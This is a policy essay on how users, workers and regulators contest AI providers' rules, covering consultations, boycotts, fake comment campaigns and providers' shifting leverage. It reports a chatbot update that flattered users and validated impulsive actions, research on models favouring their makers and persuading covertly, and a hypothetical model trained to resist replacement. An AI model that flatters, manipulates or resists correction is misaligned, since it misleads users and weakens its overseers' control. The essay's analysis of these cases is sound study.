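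Users who threaten to leave over military surveillance are much closer to the civil rights boycott, while software companies that agree on the highest price they will pay for an API are closer to the lawyers. Members who depend on the API for their business should therefore get legal advice before a campaign discusses prices. EU competition law applies to businesses, so it doesn't stop consumers from acting together over products for their own use. Since 2022 the European Commission's guidelines have also allowed many self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively over their working conditions.

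#### Who speaks for the users

A union's authority comes from the workers it represents. In the United States, organisers generally need signatures from 30 percent of a group of workers to get an election, and then a majority of the votes cast to win it. Facebook set 30 percent as a minimum turnout, which is a much harder test because union elections have no minimum turnout.

The number of signatures organisers need depends on how the group is defined. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so a 30 percent threshold would require 360 million signatures. Labour law usually defines a smaller unit of workers with shared interests, such as the drivers at one depot. If GPT-4o's daily users had formed such a unit and numbered 100,000, organisers would have needed 30,000 signatures. The petitions to save the model collected more than 20,000.

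A small unit's agreement to keep GPT-4o could take computing power from other users, who would have no say in it. A union contract also covers workers who voted against the union, but users may be less willing to accept being bound by an organisation they have never heard of. Free users, subscribers, parents and businesses want different things from the same model, and people who don't use it may suffer from its mistakes.

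There is little experience to draw on. Datavakbond, a Dutch "data labour union", tried to bargain with technology companies on behalf of the people who supply their data, and Open Future describes it as a failure. SAG-AFTRA had about 160,000 members when it voted on its 2023 contract, and 38 percent of those eligible took part, even though they had just been on strike for nearly four months and the contract determined their pay. Few chatbot users have so much at stake in a single decision.

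### Participation without power

Critics of public consultation argue that it can make a company's decisions look legitimate without giving anyone else control over them. They usually cite Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation" (1969), which has manipulation at the bottom, consultation in the middle and citizen control at the top. In *Beyond Participatory AI* (2024), Maas and Moreno Inglés use the term "participation-washing" for exercises in which talk of empowerment hides a company's private gain. They argue that participation needs legal "teeth", and that people with real power could refuse to let a system be built, an option companies rarely offer.

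None of the consultations above asked whether a company should build its model. Participants only proposed and voted on principles, ranked answers or discussed how people should use AI. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that traditional AI practice at best informs or consults people. They place companies that collect public input but make the decision themselves second from the bottom on their own four-level scale.

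Publishing a detailed set of rules can have a similar effect. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that Claude's constitution is so thorough that it seems to settle questions that should stay open to public debate, such as whether AI should help choose bombing targets. Lawfare raises the narrower question of whether outsiders who examine the constitution will get any real authority to amend it.

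The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the demand for more participation. Participation takes time and money and can produce worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification. A state's power to coerce people justifies participation in its decisions, but Himmelreich argues that AI doesn't create new forms of coercion. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies are subject to AI because they can't avoid it in medicine, finance or the courts.

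That reply is convincing for a system that a hospital or welfare office uses to make decisions about people. It is weaker for a subscriber who dislikes ChatGPT's tone and can switch to Claude. The case for binding participation is therefore strongest where people can't leave, but the consultations have mostly been about products they can stop using.

Consultations can still change rules. One gave Claude a principle on disability, and the model trained on the public's full list of principles was measurably less biased. OpenAI amended its Model Spec after hearing from people who had no leverage over it and hadn't threatened to leave or stop work. A representative sample also includes people who would never join a campaign, while protests mainly draw those who care most.

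Both companies also published their data, though neither had to. Anyone can check which of the public's principles Anthropic left out, and a later campaign can cite those principles as evidence that its demand has support beyond its own members.

Cases in which a consultation made a company accept a rule it firmly opposed are harder to find. Anthropic already had about half of the 95 ideas from its consultation, and it adopted one. OpenAI's reviewers could reject any proposal on principle or because it wasn't feasible. Both cases are consistent with a company that wants to learn what people think but doesn't intend to give up control.

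A group invited to such an exercise can bargain over its terms before accepting. It can ask to put some of its own questions to the participants, and it can ask the company to answer every proposal in writing by a fixed date, with reasons for each refusal. Meta already has to respond publicly to its Oversight Board's recommendations. The Stack Exchange strikers won a promise of consultation by withholding their work. An invited group can similarly withhold its participation, which a company needs if it wants a representative public panel for its next set of rules.

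## Deciding whether a demand should be granted

A provider can be right to refuse a popular demand or grant an unpopular one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, but began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered people.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made the April update. Late in training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals score answers on qualities such as whether they are correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and the weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the model behaves. The update included the reward for thumbs-up ratings, changes to memory, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI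 believes together they left the main signal too weak to keep flattery in check.

Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even if nobody asked for flattery.

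The new version of ChatGPT did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before a launch measured flattery, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, people liked the new version. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that they were also more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to praise users and keep them talking, but OpenAI launched it anyway because test users had responded well.

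The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained that ChatGPT's praise was absurd. When one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised concerns about users' safety.

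After the complaints, OpenAI went back only as far as its late-March version, which had also been too flattering, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Why approval doesn't add up to a judgment

Someone who clicks thumbs-up is judging one answer, usually just after reading it and before they can know where its advice will lead. They aren't deciding how ChatGPT should talk to everyone else. If 1,000 people each get $1 worth of pleasure from a flattering answer, and 20 of them later each make a $100 mistake because of it, the group is $1,000 worse off even though every rating was positive.

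People who never used the chatbot may also be harmed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. The flattered participants were about 25 percent more convinced that they were right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the flattering answers 9 percent higher in quality, but these ratings did not include the views of the people they had quarrelled with. The researchers measured intentions rather than later behaviour, so it is unknown whether the flattered participants actually apologised less.

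Cohen and Suzor treat both A/B tests and polls as ways of adding up preferences, and argue that the majority's choice is not the same as the public interest. Everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, for example, but if the harassment falls mostly on a small minority, most people may not recognise the threat. Some voting systems give more weight to people who feel strongly, but this doesn't restrain a majority that strongly opposes equal treatment. Constitutions deal with this problem by preventing an ordinary vote from removing some rights.

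The users who complained about the April update may have been a minority too. But they had published examples that anyone could judge, and OpenAI came to agree with them.

### Four tests for a demand

A provider or campaigner judging a demand can start by asking how many of the people affected by the rule support the demand. A petition gives no information about people who are happy with the rule, but a representative sample includes them, as in the consultations on Claude and the Model Spec. But low support alone isn't a reason to reject a demand. If a chatbot refused to describe photographs of people to blind users, a fix might matter to only one user in a thousand and still be right.

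Harm to people who don't use the system matters more than harm to users, because non-users can't protect themselves by changing a setting or leaving. For example, a user who wants help finding an ex-partner's new address could put the ex-partner at risk, while a user who wants blunter criticism of her own poems bears the consequences herself.

A provider should want more evidence before granting a demand if any resulting harm would be hard to reverse. OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, so it risks little by trying a new personality on volunteers. But restoring the old rule doesn't always undo the damage. For example, it doesn't give a job back to someone who quit on a flattering chatbot's advice.

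Finally, a demand's popularity should count in its favor only if its supporters are real and mean what they appear to say. A demand with some fake supporters can still be sound, but it has to succeed on its merits alone.

Providers can grant some demands more easily by adding an option than by changing everyone's default. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the flattery, that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. It later let people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky". Adding an option doesn't help when it would harm people other than the user who chooses it.

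### Rules that pressure shouldn't repeal

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both contain rules that no user can switch off, including bans on producing sexual material involving children and on helping to make weapons capable of mass killing. The case for keeping these rules firm is that the likely victims can't take part in a campaign and the harm is permanent. A provider also can't relax a rule on biological weapons for a month as a trial, because even one successful attack would be unacceptable.

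Rules on human oversight, which are meant to stop a model from resisting correction or shutdown, protect people's ability to fix other mistakes. OpenAI could end the flattery because it could replace the model. If devoted users persuaded a provider to train a model to resist replacement, the provider might be unable to make the changes a later campaign demanded.

One objection is that providers write the list of safety rules themselves. A company can call a rule a safety rule when its actual aim is to save money or avoid embarrassment, and outsiders often can't see the evidence behind it. Anthropic disclosed in a safety document that it limits Claude Fable 5's help with advanced AI development, but such a limit could also hold back competitors.

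The Foundation for Freedom Online, a critic of what it calls the censorship industry, extends this suspicion to outside experts in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It argues that a partisan class of supposedly neutral evaluators is seeking control over AI. It points out that one safety researcher had called for special restrictions on Donald Trump, and that the evaluator METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its revenue from the US government. Experts' politics and funding are a fair reason to ask who chooses the reviewers, but they don't show that the experts' findings are wrong.

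Providers also face commercial pressure to weaken protections. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems in a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A rule offers the public little protection if the provider refuses to relax it for users but will do so to meet a growth target.

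#### Reasoned challenge and independent review

An intermediate position would let users challenge such rules with reasons and have them independently reviewed, but wouldn't let them force a repeal through pressure. Suppose a charity for survivors of child abuse finds that a chatbot, because of its ban on abusive material, refuses to help members write statements for court. The charity could submit the refused prompts and argue that the ban is broader than it needs to be. A reviewer whom the provider can't dismiss would examine the evidence, publish reasons and, if the charity was right, order narrower wording without lifting the ban. A petition with ten thousand signatures might get the charity an earlier hearing but wouldn't affect the result.

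To deal with mislabelled rules, the reviewer would first decide whether a rule belonged on the firm list. A rule would belong there only if it prevented severe, irreversible harm to people who hadn't accepted the risk. A ban on swearing would fail that test, so users could campaign against it in the ordinary way.

Reviewers' independence is difficult to secure. Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owners. Cohen and Suzor suggest protecting reviewers from arbitrary dismissal, letting shareholders or an independent committee appoint them, and limiting the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Reviewers also need to explain their decisions. When OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman in 2023, it gave no clear and persuasive reasons, so the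 decision looked arbitrary, and pressure from staff and investors soon brought him back.

A reviewer may be unable to publish the evidence for a weapons rule without spreading dangerous knowledge, so the public would have to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Review is also slow, while public anger helped end the flattery update within days. A provider could reasonably let public pressure trigger a temporary restriction but wait for a review before removing a protection. This would leave some excessive restrictions in place for longer, so the review would need a deadline.

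### Fake supporters

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that more than 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. The campaign hired companies that collect consumers' details, and these companies made up the comments. Fortune (2021) quotes the campaign's aim of giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", but the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old student also submitted 7.7 million comments opposing the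 repeal under invented names.

Investigators can catch crude fakes by looking for repeated text, but AI makes this harder because it can word every letter differently. In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against proposed fees on new gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI help with writing letters. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that an agenda item there usually attracts only a handful. Staff examined language patterns and metadata, then contacted about 175 of the listed senders, according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, and three said they hadn't sent anything.

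This doesn't show that 60 percent of the comments were fake. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, and the 170 people who didn't answer may have differed from those who did. A random sample with 400 replies would reduce the margin of error to about 5 points. Some of the opposition was genuine, since about 250 people joined the board meeting and many spoke against the fees. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) records a later request for an official inquiry.

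Several groups have used similar methods in disputes over AI:

- In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the company announced that it had banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes one whose operators posed as Americans and campaigned against US data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an interest in publicising this.
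- Build American AI, a group with industry backing, admitted that an outside vendor had run several anonymous accounts on X, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Obsolete reports that two accounts linked to the group appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate.
- Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers had probably received money to promote articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Few of their posts disclosed it.

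Companies also organise campaigns against competitors. In 2022 *The Washington Post* reported that Meta had paid a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, to turn the public against TikTok, partly by placing opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers. Readers could not tell that a rival was behind these pieces.

Investigators often find such campaigns through small inconsistencies. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* began with an interview request from a "Michael Chen", who offered only written questions and wrote from a generic address. Searches found no such reporter publicly associated with the site. OpenAI could see that the people posing as Americans wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which readers of the posts could not see.

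A campaign about a chatbot could ask a trusted third party to check that each signature belongs to a different, established account, then give the provider only the total. This would protect users who don't want a company that stores their private conversations to know they criticised it. The campaign should also disclose who pays for it. People who knowingly sign the same letter are real participants, even if their action is coordinated. Cohen and Suzor see coordination as a problem only when it is unanticipated and hidden from scrutiny. A few fake signatures shouldn't disqualify the real ones, because a rival could then discredit any campaign by using bots to sign it.

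### Two demands compared

Around the start of 2026, a new editing feature in Grok, the chatbot built into X, let people alter photographs of others with prompts such as "remove her clothes". SpaceDaily reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* notes that some of the originals may already have been sexual, and cites a lower *New York Times* estimate of 1.8 million images over a slightly different period. X announced restrictions on January 14, after victims and regulators protested and several countries banned Grok (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

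The feature was popular, so a count of satisfied users would have favoured keeping it. But the people in the pictures hadn't agreed to anything, and nobody can take back an image once others have copied it.

Some supporters of GPT-4o demanded an end to safety routing, which moved sensitive conversations to another model. They seem to have participated genuinely, but the people most at risk were unlikely to be among them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate would be about 560,000 people. Keeman and Keeman ran a scripted conversation with a lonely retiree, in which GPT-4o's score for detecting a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini's barely dropped. That evidence is limited because the first author's company owns the scoring software, no human experts checked the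 scores, and the experiment did not test the model that the router used.

| Test | Stop Grok from undressing real people | End all safety routing in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Does it speak for the people affected? | Yes, for the people in the pictures | Only partly, since people in crisis rarely campaign |
| Would non-users bear the cost? | No, it protects them | Sometimes, as when a missed crisis harms a family |
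| Could the provider undo the harm if it was wrong to agree? | Yes, by restoring the feature | Not if someone had died |
| Is the participation real? | Yes | Apparently |
| Decision | Grant | Refuse |

The users who objected to routing still had a good case for a narrower demand, since the router had also diverted harmless messages. OpenAI could have shown the model's name on every reply at no risk to anyone. It could also have tested a less sensitive router on old conversations, with clinicians checking for missed crises, before using it with anyone who might be in danger.

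## Which methods keep their force as AI systems grow more capable

A provider can refuse even a justified demand if it needs nothing from the people making that demand. Every method of contesting a rule threatens something providers need, such as money, data, labour, public approval or legal permission. As AI systems improve, providers need less of some of these and more of others. Company accounts and experiments document part of this change, but the largest effects on labour are still only forecast.

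### Money from businesses and from subscribers

Anthropic earns most of its money from metered use by developers and companies. Usage charges made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21 percent, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the company's filings for its stock market listing. Companies buy some of those subscriptions, so individual subscribers supply less than 21 percent.

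In the year to September 30, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic. There were 950 such customers a year earlier, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The large customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The average was roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one, so losing one average large customer would cost Anthropic as much as losing about 9,600 small ones. The large customers include some "prosumers", people who buy for themselves but use the product as heavily as a business, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

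OpenAI still depends much more on consumers, but less than it did. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that the company had "entered the year at 60-40" in favour of consumers, according to a person at the meeting quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. She reportedly added that business revenue had since overtaken consumer revenue, months ahead of plan.

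Consumers' smaller share of OpenAI's revenue has weakened consumer boycotts only a little. To cut total revenue by 1 percent, a boycott would have had to remove 1.7 percent of consumer spending at the start of the year, and 2 percent once consumers supplied half of revenue. The company's growth has weakened boycotts more. Its annualised revenue had roughly doubled in a year when Friar spoke, so a given number of cancellations removed about half as large a share as before. Free users may also be losing influence. In December 2026 OpenAI wanted its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

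These splits don't separate government customers, but contract sizes give a rough idea of their share. Even if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million of its contract with OpenAI in one year, that would be 0.5 percent of the $40 billion in annualised revenue that The Next Web reported. Governments have far more influence over providers as regulators than as customers.

#### Why large customers have leverage

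Anthropic's agreements to buy or lease computing capacity totaled about $895 billion by November 2026, according to Sacra. Tully reports that 70 percent of an earlier $630 billion total was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share even if customers leave and the capacity goes unused.

A loss of revenue therefore reduces profit more than it would at a company that could cut its costs to match. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, or about $2.5 billion. If revenue had been 10 percent lower and costs unchanged, that profit would have fallen by $1.7 billion, or two-thirds. To cause that drop, subscribers would have had to withdraw nearly half of all subscription revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so two of them could have caused the same drop.

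Businesses can also make credible threats to leave. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one technology company called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. In Besanson's model, a provider that sells both AI models and its own applications gains less from giving rival developers worse service when those developers would leave more readily.

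Most of these customers leave over price, quality or competition, but rules can matter too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Claude Fable's data retention terms among the company's difficulties in the third quarter, when growth slowed. A group of individual users could try to recruit large customers who dislike the same rule. That should be easier when the complaint is about data retention than when it is about the retirement of a model with a pleasant personality.

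A campaign for stricter enforcement can also be harder to win because users are asking the company to give up some of its revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

#### Buying shares

Users can become part-owners of a provider once it lists its shares, but owning shares gives them little say at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the seven founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

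As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct", which presumably includes its users. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue over this balance if together they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Twenty thousand users with $100 of shares each would qualify. They would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest. But the lawsuit could force the company to explain its decision in public.

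### Which human data providers still need

A model can learn mathematics and programming with very little new human data, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it mathematical problems with known answers and programming tasks with automatic tests. The model tried each problem many times, a program checked the results, and training made the successful attempts more likely. Nobody had to write worked solutions or rate the answers. R1-Zero's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

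But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the version it released, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples and used human preferences to train the model to be more helpful in general. A program can check a sum but can't settle whether a joke is funny or whether a chatbot should have discussed someone's medication. The rules that users contest mostly involve questions that programs can't settle, so users' judgements are still relevant.

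Providers can partly replace those judgements as well. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues at Google trained one summarisation model on people's preferences and another on preferences generated by a language model. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to those of a baseline without this training 73 percent of the time, and the second model's 71 percent. Anthropic's method of training Claude on a written constitution works in a similar way. In such a system, changing a written rule may affect the model more than withholding thousands of ratings.

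People on a data strike can't expect a provider's models to deteriorate from training on their own output, because the provider can keep the human text it already has. Some people argue that this deterioration means AI will always need fresh human writing. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed it when they repeatedly trained a small language model on text from its predecessor. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. But each round had mostly replaced the original data. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human text and added the generated text to it, the models didn't collapse.

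Records of how people use a product are harder to replace. In 2025 the coding tool Cursor described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The tool handled more than 400 million requests a day and learned from which suggestions users accepted. A new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Cursor released updated models and collected new data within hours, so Cursor users who coordinated their behaviour could affect the product much sooner than a group of chatbot users could, though the company would also notice sooner. No group is known to have tried this.

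### How much labour AI has replaced

Providers need less routine human labelling than before but still pay well for expertise. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators and said it would greatly expand its team of specialists. The next month Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in total. A lawyer who writes test cases for a model therefore has more leverage than someone who labels photographs, at least until the model can write those test cases itself.

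AI can also give workers a reason to strike while making the strike easier to defeat. In July 2025, moderators at TikTok's Berlin office stopped work over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. They asked for severance pay and longer notice. Workers whose employer already plans to replace them can delay the replacement, but they can't threaten the company with much else.

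Companies sometimes overestimate how many people they can replace. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality and said the company would recruit people again. This is only partly reassuring, because the assistants available in 2026 are much better than the one Klarna used.

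#### Inside the laboratories

Staff at AI companies have had more leverage than anyone else in the disputes so far. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. In 2026, staff objections probably did more than the boycott to change the Pentagon contract.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research explained most of the speedup.

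Automating part of a research project can at first give the remaining human researchers more leverage. Suppose a project needs 80 days of programming and 20 days of deciding which experiments to run and what they mean. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, 71 percent of which go to the decisions. Programmers who stop work now cause little delay, but the people who make the decisions can hold up almost everything. If AI then makes the decisions ten times as fast too, the project takes ten days, and neither group can delay it much by stopping work.

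*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments, drew the conclusions, and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The test did not cover setting a company's research goals or taking responsibility for a launch.

Full replacement is still a forecast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in November that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If that is right, employees who want a binding rule on an issue such as military use have a better chance of winning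 one now than in a few years.

### A chatbot that argues about its own rules

Users increasingly discuss decisions with a chatbot before they act, and some will ask it whether its provider's rules are fair. The provider could then use the chatbot to answer every complaint in a private, patient conversation, which few companies have ever been able to do.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with about 77,000 participants, found that models persuaded mainly by filling the conversation with relevant facts and claims, which helps explain these results. Training a model to persuade made it up to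 51 percent more persuasive, but the more persuasive models made more false statements.

Covert persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinions by 21 points.

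So a provider that wanted to defuse a campaign would probably be more effective if its chatbot openly defended the rule than if it slanted thousands of unrelated answers. Open persuasion is also easier to detect. But a 1-point effect isn't negligible, since 1 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people. Neither experiment concerned a provider's own rules. Users might discount a company's defence of itself, or they might believe it because they trust an assistant that has helped them for months.

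There is some evidence that chatbots favour their makers. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for manipulative habits and found that several favoured their developers' own products. OpenAI has promised not to use ChatGPT's system messages to compromise objectivity, and a group of users can test that promise. Members could ask ChatGPT, Claude and an open-weight model for the best case against one of OpenAI's rules and the best case against a similar rule of Anthropic's, then have people score the answers without seeing which model wrote them. If each commercial model argued less well against its own maker, the group could publish the results as evidence of bias.

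Persuasive chatbots can help users contest a rule as well as help the provider defend it. Someone who struggles to explain why a rule harms them can use a chatbot to write a clear complaint, and can get counterarguments from a rival provider's model. The provider has the advantage that users encounter the rule in its own system.

### Models used only inside companies

Leaving a provider affects only the products it sells. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, and use some of them for their own research. Customers can't cancel subscriptions to these models, test them for bias or notice that their rules have changed.

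Restricted release is an intermediate case. According to Sacra, Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, but has different safeguards and is open only to approved users in cybersecurity and life sciences. In Besanson's model of such arrangements, the chosen partners' advantage grows with how much better the restricted model is than the public one and how exclusively the provider reserves it for them. Competition between public models doesn't erode that advantage, because outsiders who switch between public models still can't get the restricted one.

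Keeping the strongest models inside the company can be the safer choice. A provider that limits a model able to break into computer networks protects people who never use it, and a campaign to open such a model to everyone would deserve the same scrutiny as other irreversible harms. But a company that uses AI internally to speed up its own research also makes decisions that affect outsiders, who can't see them. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its estimate, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

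Employees, regulators and investors can still contest rules on internal use. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The public doesn't receive those summaries, so a campaign would depend on an official or an employee to act.

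### Government control over releases

In 2026 the US government began to decide when some models could reach the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that year had called for a voluntary system of early government access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. However, an October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

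For those 19 days Anthropic could not have granted a demand to restore the models. Subscribers who cancelled in protest would have punished a company that also wanted the models restored. When a government makes the decision, users need the methods that citizens use against governments, such as lawsuits, lobbying and elections. The provider may be an ally. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

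In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) expects much more government control. He argues that military AI will split permanently from commercial AI and develop on a classified track that the public can't see or govern. He adds that a government gains independence by running open-weight models itself, because no company can then withdraw them or impose a usage policy. Neither his claim that open models had already matched the best commercial ones nor his claim that larger training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains has held up. But his argument about control only requires open models to be good enough for the government's purposes. If they are, and a boycott makes a company refuse military work, the government may switch to an open model and continue the same work.

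#### Permission to build

Capable AI also increases providers' need for land, electricity and local permits, and residents can withhold some of these. A town council can refuse a permit even to a company with a billion users, and the company can't replace the council with AI. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of US data centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

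Most of these residents object to noise, water use and electricity prices, not to how a chatbot behaves. A group of users would have to persuade them to add a demand about the company's rules, and planning law often prevents officials from considering such a demand. Companies can also build elsewhere. Even so, local opposition is one of the few sources of leverage that have grown with the industry.

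### AI agents that work for users

The same abilities that help providers could make collective action easier. An agent could monitor a group's test prompts every night, compare several providers' terms, export a member's files and rebuild her settings on another service. Members could then switch more easily, which would make their threat to leave more credible.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, tested how well agents shop in a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right options. But all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times more advantage from replying quickly than from making a better offer. An agent that chose between AI providers this way would favor the one that replied first. The models have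 improved since then, but users would still need to check how an agent reached its recommendation.

Businesses can also try to block such agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its browser agent from shopping on Amazon's site on users' behalf. A provider could use its terms of service to forbid an agent from testing its chatbot or moving thousands of accounts at once.

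#### Writing appeals and agreeing on demands

There is modest evidence that AI helps with complaints. Shin, Kim and Shin studied complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that companies were more likely to offer relief when the text showed signs of AI assistance. People who use AI may differ from other complainants in ways that affect the outcome, but in an accompanying experiment, participants also looked more favourably on complaints that a model had edited. Marketing claims can't replace such tests. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

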